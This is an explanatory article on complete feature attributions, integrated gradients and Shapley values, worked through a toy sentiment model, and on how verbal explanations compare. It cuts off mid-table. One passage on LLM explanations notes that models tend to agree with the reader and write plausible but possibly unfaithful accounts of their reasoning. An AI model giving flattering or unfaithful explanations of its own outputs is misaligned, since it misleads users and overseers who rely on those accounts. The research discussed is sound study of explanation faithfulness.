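# Complete feature attributions and verbal explanations of neural networks

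## Two ways to explain one output

Feature attributions and verbal explanations are two ways to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, that measure how much each part contributed to the output. A verbal explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable to people, often use both for the same output, but converting one into the other is surprisingly hard.

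A neural network can be treated here as a mathematical function. Its input is a row of numbers called the input features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the entries in a loan application, or the words of a film review converted to numbers. Its output is a score, such as the probability that the review is favourable. Computing that score takes a great deal of arithmetic. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field: ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture. Nobody would learn much from reading through all of these, so an explanation has to be shorter.

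*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. A network F takes features x₁ to xₙ and returns a number. An attribution is a list a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of anything to explain. The paper uses a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline can be a black picture for an image, or zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word for text. The paper applied its method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. As expected, "how many" received high scores where the network predicted a numeric answer. The method also revealed that the irrelevant word "charles" triggered predictions of a yes/no answer.

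### A toy sentiment model

A very small function is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let n be 1 when the word "not" is present in a text and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 when "good" is present and 0 otherwise. The sentiment score is

f = 2g − 3ng

where a positive score means praise and a negative one means complaint.

| Text contains | n | g | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
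| "good" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The natural baseline is the text with neither word, which scores 0. The term −3ng is an interaction, meaning an effect that two or more features produce only together. Removing either word from "not good" removes the whole −3, and "not" by itself doesn't change the score.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treat words as present or absent in this way. They expect a real sentiment network to represent negation as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and they write that a network with no detectable interaction of this kind needs fixing. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in a paper also called *Explaining Explanations*, gave two networks the sentence "this movie was not bad" and found the interaction in only one. DistilBERT, a pre-trained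 language model that they had adapted to film reviews, rated the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence, and their method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" even though "bad" counted as negative. A simpler network without pre-training rated the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence. Its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

The toy model's output for "not good" is −1. A verbal explanation of this output is that "not" reverses "good". A feature attribution instead gives one score to "not" and one to "good". The standard methods compute these scores either by averaging each word's effect on the output over the orders in which the two words could enter the text, or by adding up gradients on the way from the baseline to the input. With either method, the two scores add up to −1.

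A person who reads the sentence and knows that "good" is praise can predict that "not good" will come out as a complaint, but not that it will score −1. If anything, they would guess −2 from the word "reverses". They also can't tell from the sentence that "not" alone scores 0. A person who reads the pair of scores gets the exact total and each word's share of it, but the list has no entry for the two words together, which is where the reversal happens.

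### Three meanings of "complete"

Calling the list complete and the sentence incomplete is ambiguous, because the literature on explanation uses "complete" for at least three properties. Only one of them definitely holds for the toy model's list of scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution complete if its scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In the toy model that difference is −1 − 0 = −1. Game theorists, who developed Shapley values (a rule for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players), call the same property efficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues present it only as a sanity check that the accounting is "somewhat comprehensive". They consider it clearly desirable when someone uses the network's score as a quantity, for instance to set an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

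Gilpin and colleagues instead define completeness as how accurately an explanation describes the system's operation. An explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. In this sense, every computer program has a perfectly complete explanation, which is a printout of all its operations and parameters. For the toy model, this is f = 2g − 3ng, an ideal explanation. For ResNet, it includes 50 million numbers, so Gilpin and colleagues treat completeness and readability as a trade-off.

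In the remaining sense, completeness is coverage of causes. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes an early version from a 2013 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a recommender system. They varied the soundness of explanations ("nothing but the truth") separately from their completeness ("the whole truth"), and found that completeness was important for participants to form an accurate picture of the system. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) compares correctness and completeness to precision and recall. An explanation is correct if the model used the causes it gives, and complete if it gives all the causes the model used.

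Researchers disagree about how much a verbal explanation should cover. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask that the reasoning a language model writes out disclose all *critical* causal aspects of its conclusion, though not every internal computation. They make this one of the conditions of faithfulness, so an explanation that omits a critical cause is unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) hold that an explanation can omit a real influence and still be faithful in what it does contain. They think it unreasonable to expect a natural-language explanation to capture every influential factor, because turning a computation spread across a whole network into a linear story is lossy compression.

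From here on, "completeness" means only the adding-up property, and an "exhaustive" explanation is one that names every causal influence on the output. Even in the toy model, a complete explanation may not be exhaustive. A list that gives 0 to "not" and −1 to "good" is complete because it sums to −1, but it gives no credit to the word that turned praise into complaint. The sentence "'good' adds 2, and 'not' together with 'good' takes away 3" is exhaustive, but completeness does not apply to it because it is not a list with one score per feature.

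### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. A complete feature attribution or a verbal explanation may lack either.

Their example of plausibility on its own is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then explains another model's decisions. Training makes its text resemble what a person would write, but doesn't tie that text to the calculation behind the decision. In the film-review example, "'Not' reverses 'bad'" fairly describes how DistilBERT handles the sentence. It reads equally well as an explanation of the simpler network's output, even though it is false for that network.

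People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by examining it more closely. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it. An explanation can even be useful without being faithful. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors because the odd-looking explanations would make them doubt the wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached any of its answers.

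People can make the same mistake with attributions. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. They cite work in which heat maps meant to explain an image classifier closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a classifier.

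Fluent text is a more serious case, though, because language models are so good at producing it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why their explanations convince people. Developers optimise the models for coherent and helpful responses, the models tend to agree with the reader, and ordinary language feels transparent. But a model generates its explanation the same way as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its prediction. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) adds that explanations may well become more plausible as models become more capable, but not necessarily more faithful.

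Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how persuasive such explanations are. They showed high-school graduates exam problems too hard for most of them to check, each with an AI's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted it 57.3% of the time, while those who also saw a paragraph arguing for it accepted it 66.0% of the time. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and DeepSeek V3 wrote the paragraphs, so the persuasive text came from a model that had no part in choosing the answers. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.9% to 75.0%. Acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from the study's accuracy figures, rose only from about 53% to about 58%, and with 25 people in each group that difference could be chance. The study is therefore fair evidence that such text persuades people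 but weak evidence that it misleads them, and it did not test whether the text was faithful.

What models write about themselves also carries some information about their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that every model it studied produced explanations that helped other models predict its behaviour. For the best of them, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. That would be hard to achieve if the explanations had no connection with the model's decisions. The result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of sorting explanations into faithful and unfaithful. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because any explanation approximates the process and so loses something.

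### Where the sentence comes from

A verbal explanation can reach the reader in two quite different ways. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares them on the same question-answering models.

One way to explain an output is with a verbalised attribution, a verbal explanation that a template or a language model writes from attribution scores. Hong and Roth first computed which sentences and words of a passage most influenced an answer, then put the top-ranked ones into fixed wording. For the toy model, one of their templates would produce "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are 'not' and 'good'." This is true but leaves out the reversal. In another condition, they instructed a language model to rewrite the selected evidence as one fluent sentence without adding anything.

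Developers of other tools make the same choice between rules and rewriting. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, uses a language model only to put scores into words. Its developers don't ask the model for its own explanation of the decision because they expect it to be unfaithful. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for image classifiers, uses no language model. It adds up Shapley values for shapes in the picture and fills in phrases of the form "[size] [geometry] structure" by fixed rules. The paper presents this as a guarantee that the text stays strictly faithful to the Shapley values, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether those values are faithful to the network.

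The other way to explain an output is a self-explanation, in which a language model explains its own answer in words without using the scores. It can do this before the answer, as a chain of thought in which it reasons step by step, or after it, as a post hoc justification. The toy model cannot explain itself this way because it outputs only a number. A language model asked whether "not good" is praise, and why, might well reply that "not" reverses "good". A competent speaker of English would write the same thing, and it may or may not describe the calculation that produced the model's answer.

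The two kinds of explanation differ in how easily they can be checked. A verbalised attribution is based on a list of scores, so anyone can compare the text with the list to see whether the rewording has left something out or, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn can happen, invented a causal claim. A self-explanation comes with no such list, so someone would have to compute one separately and then argue that it is the right thing to compare the text with. Sundararajan and colleagues grant that their method addresses neither the interactions between features nor the logic the network employs. This leaves three questions: what anyone can learn about a network from scores that add up exactly, why a complete list of scores still does not read as a reason, and whether such a list is a suitable standard for judging a verbal explanation.

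## How attributions are made to add up

Leave-one-out scores, which measure how a model's output changes when each word is deleted in turn, need not add up to that output. The toy model gives "not good" an output of −1. Deleting "not" leaves "good", which scores 2, so "not" gets −1 − 2 = −3. Deleting "good" leaves "not", which scores 0, so "good" gets −1. The two scores add up to −4 instead of −1 because this method counts the interaction of −3 twice. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), a study of attributions for language models, uses a similar two-feature example to show this.

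Gradients have the same problem. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If n and g can take any value between 0 and 1, so that a word can be half present, the gradient is −3g for "not" and 2 − 3n for "good". For "not good" these are −3 and −1, which again add up to −4. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that multiplying each feature by its gradient gives a complete attribution only if the function is linear and so has no interactions between features.

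Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid the double counting by tracking how the output changes as the features move from their baseline values to their actual values. They divide each change in the output among the features, so the shares have to add up to the total change.

### Following a path

Sundararajan and colleagues move the input along a straight line. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline x′ when α = 0 and the input x when α = 1. If the baseline is a black picture, the points in between are darker versions of the picture. The integrated-gradients score of feature i is

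aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In words, the score is the distance the feature travels times its average gradient along the way.

To see why these scores add up, write h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, h changes at a rate equal to the sum of every feature's gradient times its speed. On a straight line, feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so

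h′(α) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores aᵢ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives h(1) − h(0), which equals F(x) − F(x′).

In the toy model, n and g both equal α along the line from the text with neither word to "not good". The gradient for "not" is −3α, which averages −1.5, and the gradient for "good" is 2 − 3α, which averages 0.5. These averages are the words' scores, and they sum to −1. The gradient for "good" falls from 2 to −1 along the line, so its negative values partly cancel its positive ones in the average.

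The proof requires gradients to exist along the path. Most neural networks have kinks where the gradient doesn't exist, but isolated kinks don't affect an integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where the path runs along a kink. If F is the larger of x₁ and x₂, and the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are equal at every point on the path. The gradient therefore doesn't exist anywhere on it, and the scores are undefined.

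The proof works for a curved path too, if the formula for the speed is changed. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives the same total, but different paths divide it differently among the features. Completeness also holds separately on each stretch of a path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, used this to split the scores for three image classifiers between an earlier and a later stretch of the path. For Inception-v3, on average, 90% of the change in output occurred in the first 28% of the path. The scores from the rest of the path had to sum to only the remaining 10%, but their absolute values added up to about 2.5 times as much as those from the first stretch, because large positive and negative scores cancelled out.

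### Averaging over orderings

Shapley values use sudden switches instead of a smooth path. Every feature starts at its baseline value. The features then jump to their input values one at a time, in some order, and each gets whatever change in the output its own jump causes. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have jumped and the rest have not. If three features jump in the order 1, 2, 3, their scores are

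v({1}) − v(∅),  v({1, 2}) − v({1}),  v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2})

where ∅ is the empty set. In the sum of these scores, v({1}) and v({1, 2}) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only v({1, 2, 3}) − v(∅) is left, which is F(x) − F(x′). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it works for any number of features in any order. A feature's Shapley value is its average score over all the orderings. Since the scores from every ordering have the same sum, their averages have that sum too.

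The toy model has just two orderings:

| Order | "not" gets | "good" gets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "good" first | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The usual formula groups together the orderings that give a feature the same score. For a network with d features, it is

aᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which the members of S, and no other features, come before i.

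Shapley values were designed for games in which a player either takes part or doesn't, so v has to define what it means for a feature to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the version above, with a single baseline, Baseline Shapley. The survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes versions that draw the values of absent features from many baselines. In those versions, v(∅) is an average output, and the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and that average. The best-known implementation is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

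### Two complete methods that disagree

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the toy model, but not in general. For example, the output of F = x₁x₂² rises from 0 to 1 as the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On the straight line between these points, x₁ = x₂ = α. The gradient for x₁ is x₂² = α², which averages 1/3, and the gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages 2/3. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1/3 and 2/3. For Shapley values, the features jump from 0 to 1 one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both have jumped, so the second feature to jump gets the whole increase of 1. Each feature is second in half of the orderings, so the scores are 1/2 and 1/2.

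The two methods disagree because they evaluate the function at different inputs. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) observes that Baseline Shapley depends only on the function's values at the corners of a cube, where every feature is at either its baseline value or its input value. At the corners in this example, x₂² equals x₂, so Baseline Shapley gives x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ the same attributions. Integrated gradients uses points along the cube's diagonal, where the two functions differ.

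Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a general rule for products of powers of features, with each feature measured from its baseline. Integrated gradients divides the product in proportion to the exponents, and Shapley values divide it equally among the features that appear in it. In the toy model every exponent is 1, so the two methods agree. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while Shapley values still give it 1/2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive here. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the methods somewhat subjective for another function, the smaller of x₁ and x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives everything to x₁, the feature that limits the output, and Shapley values give each feature 1/2.

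Sundararajan and Najmi show that the methods are closely related. Suppose each feature changes in many tiny jumps instead of one, and the jumps of all the features happen in random order. As the jumps get smaller, nearly every ordering stays close to the diagonal, so for a smooth function the Shapley values approach integrated gradients. Choosing between the methods therefore means deciding whether a feature should change all at once or gradually. A single jump is more natural for a word, which is either in a text or not. For pictures, Sundararajan and Najmi point out that gradual change produces dimmer versions of the original, while sudden jumps produce less realistic mixtures of black pixels and real ones.

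### What the other axioms settle

Completeness is one equation for d unknown scores. For "not good", the pairs (−3, 2) and (100, −101) are both complete. Researchers narrow the choice by adding other axioms, which are properties that they think any reasonable attribution should have. The most common are:

- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.
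- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute it.

If features can only be present or absent, exactly one method satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. Lloyd Shapley proved this in 1953, and the toy model illustrates the proof on a small scale. Its function is the sum of 2g and −3ng. "Not" is a dummy in 2g, so "good" gets the whole 2. The two words are interchangeable in −3ng, so they get −1.5 each. By linearity, the totals are −1.5 for "not" and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for "good". As Sarpong and Commey explain, the argument works for any number of features because every function of this kind is a sum of terms that each take effect only when all the features in some group are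 present.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that three properties are enough to determine the Shapley values: completeness (which they call local accuracy), a score of 0 for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation, the feature's score doesn't fall. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample, which is to always add the features in the same order. For x₁x₂x₃ with all three features equal to 1, the order 1, 2, 3 gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each. Yet this method has all three properties as Lundberg and Lee worded them. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) again presents the three properties as sufficient, but a valid proof has to assume something more, such as symmetry.

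These axioms also apply to v, which may behave differently from the network. In one version of SHAP, v(S) is the average output over the data points that match the input on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to the function y², which ignores a second feature x. In their data, x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, and that combination is very rare. Learning that x = 5 therefore raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25, so x is not a dummy in v and gets half of the increase.

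When features can take intermediate values, many methods satisfy all of these axioms, as in the example of x₁x₂². Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods, which add up gradients along some path, are the only ones that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They took the result from economics, where F is the cost of meeting several people's demands and the scores are their shares of the bill. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the result doesn't carry over to networks. In the economic setting, costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as a feature increases. Without those restrictions, the axioms also permit paths on which a feature's value reverses direction, which the original theorem excluded.

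Adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity repairs the claim. If moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, no feature may get a negative score. The only methods left are those that use a path on which no feature moves back towards the baseline, or average over several such paths. Integrated gradients uses one such path, and Shapley values average over d! of them for d features, so choosing between the two methods requires another axiom.

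One candidate axiom is proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients satisfies this with scores of 180 and 36, but Shapley values, at 170 and 46, do not. Another candidate, symmetric monotonicity, requires that if one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere, its score per unit of movement from the baseline is at least as large too. A further axiom, affine scale invariance, requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

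| Axioms, besides completeness and linearity | What they single out | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy, symmetry (features only present or absent) | Shapley values | Shapley, 1953 |
| Dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Averages over paths that never turn back | Lundstrom and colleagues |
| Non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated gradients | Lundstrom and Razaviyayn |
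| Dummy, symmetric monotonicity (smooth functions) | Integrated gradients | Lundstrom and Razaviyayn |

These theorems show which method follows from which axioms, but users still have to decide which axioms they want. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that any single method is best.

Implementation invariance rules out some complete methods. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that applies Shapley values to one layer of a network at a time. For x₁x₂x₃, with all features going from 0 to 1, Deep SHAP assigns scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first. Both sets of scores sum to 1, but they differ even though the two networks compute the same function.

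### Applying the methods to language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a software library that lets users treat single tokens or longer segments, such as the place name "Palm Coast", as features. Users also choose a baseline to replace absent features, ideally one that keeps the altered prompt natural. Naudot and colleagues use an empty prompt as the baseline.

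Integrated gradients can't move gradually from one word to another, so it works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding as a baseline, although it does not correspond to any word. They argue that unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. Each number in an embedding gets its own score, and a token's score is the sum of these. Grouping the scores this way doesn't change their total.

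The methods also need a single number as the output, but a language model produces a probability for every possible next token at every step. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, this is

log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Completeness then means that the scores of the prompt's tokens add up to the log-probability of this answer given the prompt, minus its log-probability given the baseline prompt. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so by linearity a prompt token's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for each answer token. The paper leaves out punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. Dropping such tokens after computing the scores also removes their share of the total.

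Attribution is more complicated for generated text because the model also reads the earlier tokens of its answer as input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "Le chien est" and continues with "noir". If those three words count as features, they can rightly get most of the credit for "noir", but if only the prompt's tokens count, they stay fixed and get none. The scores can be complete in either case, but they add up to different totals, so a reader needs to know which total they refer to.

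### Where the sum stops being exact

Both proofs assume exact calculation, which is rarely possible for a real network. A computer can't evaluate a gradient at every point on a line, so it averages the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to check the sum and add more points if it is too far off.

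In the toy model, the approximation with m points gives scores that sum to −1 − 3/m, while the exact sum is −1. One point gives −4, the same as multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input. Twenty points give −1.15, and 300 give −1.01. Measuring each gradient in the middle of its step instead of at the end would remove the error, but only because the toy model's gradients change at a constant rate.

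Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, measured this kind of residual, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. Their method accounts for known causal relationships among the features. If one gene regulates another, for example, the first gets credit for effects that pass through the second. This breaks the dummy axiom by design, since a gene can get credit even if the network never uses it directly. The method is complete in theory, but it has to estimate an additional rate of change numerically, which adds another source of error.

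On artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features, and with 100 steps along the path, the residual was between 0.14% and 0.20% of the change in the output. In a test with 100 features, the residual roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. The residual for ordinary integrated gradients was less than one part in ten million, but this is little evidence of how small it would be for a neural network, because the model in this experiment was linear. Its gradients were the same everywhere, so a single step would have been enough.

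Michiels and colleagues also tested a neural network that predicts, from the activity of 6,941 genes, whether a cell was exposed to the immune protein interferon-β. The median residual was 0.0675 for their method and 0.0033 for integrated gradients. These are absolute amounts because the change in output was often close to zero, which would have made percentages unstable. They did not adjust the scores to remove the residual. They think it is unlikely to affect their results, which depend only on how the scores rank the genes. That is reasonable for rankings, but anyone using the scores as quantities would need to know how large the residual is compared with the change being explained.

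Computing Shapley values exactly for d features requires evaluating 2ᵈ sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Most programs use a sample instead. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a finance paper, compares two ways of sampling. The first draws whole orderings of the features at random. When the scores from an ordering are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, so the averaged scores add up exactly however few orderings are drawn. The second draws sets separately for each feature. The intermediate terms then no longer cancel, and the sum is right only on average. The paper suggests rescaling these scores to make the sum exact.

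Randomness in a language model's answers can stop attributions from adding up, even when no sets are sampled. Naudot and colleagues score each shortened prompt by how similar the model's answer is to its answer to the full prompt. The model may answer the same shortened prompt differently the second time, so terms that should cancel may not cancel fully. Storing and reusing the first answer restores completeness.

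Other methods build the correct total into the calculation. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP fits a formula that predicts the output by adding up the scores of the features that are present. The formula must be exactly right when no features are present and when all of them are, which guarantees completeness. OddSHAP, a newer method from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), imposes the same two constraints on a different kind of formula.

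Scores can therefore add up to the correct total and still be inaccurate. Suppose a program samples only the ordering of the toy model in which "not" comes first. It gives "not" 0 and "good" −1, which add up correctly, but the true Shapley values are −1.5 and 0.5. Sampling an ordering separately for each word could give −3 and −1, which rescaling turns into −0.75 and −0.25. These also sum to −1, but "good" has the wrong sign. With integrated gradients, a large residual shows that the calculation needs more steps. Methods that force the sum to be correct leave no such residual, so their users have to check accuracy in another way, for instance by repeating the calculation with a new sample.

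## What the sum shows and what it leaves undetermined

Even when the scores are calculated exactly, there can be doubts about what they mean. In the toy model, "not" scores −1.5 and "good" scores 0.5 for the text "not good". Their sum shows that the output is 1 lower than for a text with neither word. The division between the words depends on a rule that splits the −3 interaction equally. Every complete attribution divides one difference in output, relative to one baseline, under one rule for sharing interactions. The network determines the output, but the person running the method chooses the baseline and the rule. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want researchers to report their assumptions along with the scores.

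The exact total has some use on its own. If the scores of three features out of a hundred add up to the whole difference, the other 97 scores must add up to zero. Those 97 need not each be zero, because large positive and negative scores can cancel.

### Where the scores are enough

In a linear model, each feature has a fixed weight wᵢ, and the output is a constant plus the sum of the terms wᵢxᵢ. Because the features don't interact, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), its weight times its difference from the baseline value x′ᵢ. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) cites the same formula for SHAP, with the feature's average value as the baseline.

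An insurer might charge a premium of 300 plus 10 for each year of the car's age and 50 for each past claim. A customer with a three-year-old car and two claims pays 430. Relative to a baseline customer with a five-year-old car and no claims, who pays 350, the car's age scores −20 and the claims score +100. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline (−2 years and 2 claims) recovers the weights of 10 and 50. Anyone who knows these distances and knows that the model is linear can therefore use the scores to work out how any change would affect the premium. The car's age has a negative score, even though older cars cost more to insure, because this car is newer than the baseline car.

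These scores describe the model, so they can mislead someone who uses them to learn about the world. Suppose a model predicts the weight of a parcel's contents by subtracting the weight of the box from the total. If heavy boxes are no more likely than light ones to hold heavy contents, the weight of the box has no statistical association with the weight of the contents. It still gets a score, because the model uses it to correct the total. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. This is a fault only if the user takes a high score to mean that the feature is associated with the target.

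Scores can also change when a developer retrains the model on the same data. If two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on either one. In an example from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), SHAP ranks income as the top driver in about half of 20 retrained models and debt-to-income ratio in the other half. The most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model, but a bank can't learn what drives loan defaults from the scores of one model.

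### Moving the baseline

The toy model isn't linear, and its scores for "not good" depend heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline text | Output at baseline | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| "good" | 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Every row is complete. If we start from "good" alone, only "not" changes, so it gets the whole −3. If we start from "not" alone, "good" gets −1. The score of "good" can therefore be positive, zero or negative for the same text and model.

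None of these baselines is wrong. The row that starts from "good" shows why the text is less favourable than "good", and the first row compares the text with one that has neither word. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets 0, so a complete attribution can give credit for the absence of a word only if the baseline contains that word. For example, when the text is "good", "not" gets 0 if the baseline has neither word, but its absence gets +3 if the baseline is "not good".

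Sarpong and Commey list common baselines, including all zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data, and an input suited to the type of data, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) mentions other proposals, such as picking a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero or using a generative model to learn one.

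A user who averages over many baselines still has to choose which population of baselines to use. If all four texts in the toy model serve as baselines with equal weight, "not" scores −1.125 and "good" scores −0.125. The scores add up to −1.25, which is the output of −1 minus the average baseline output of 0.25. Including more texts that contain "not" among the baselines would change the scores again.

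### A positive score for a word that lowers the output

When the baseline contains neither word, "good" scores +0.5, but deleting it from "not good" raises the output from −1 to 0. A positive score for a word therefore does not imply that deleting the word would lower the output.

Adding "good" to an empty text raises the model's output by 2, while adding it to a text containing "not" lowers the output by 1. The score for "good" is the average of these two effects, though only the second concerns the text the model received. The average is correct as a share of the total, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone edited the text.

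Bhatt and colleagues propose a test of faithfulness that is close to this kind of editing. They reset a group of features to the baseline, record how much the output changes, and repeat this for other groups of the same size. An attribution does well if the summed scores of each group correlate with the changes. Completeness guarantees that the sum equals the change only when the group contains every feature. For single words in the toy model, the scores are −1.5 and 0.5, and the changes are −3 and −1. The correlation is 1 because both scores are too high by 1.5. Two points are too few for a serious test, but the example shows that correlation does not detect an error that is equal for all features, even if the error changes a score's sign.

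### Two models with the same scores

Consider a second model with no interaction:

r = 0.5g − 1.5n

Because r is linear, its scores for "not good" are simply its two terms, −1.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "good". These are exactly the toy model's scores, and the outputs for "not good" and for the baseline are the same too. The two models nevertheless treat the other texts differently:

| Text contains | Toy model f | Second model r |
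|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0 | −1.5 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 |

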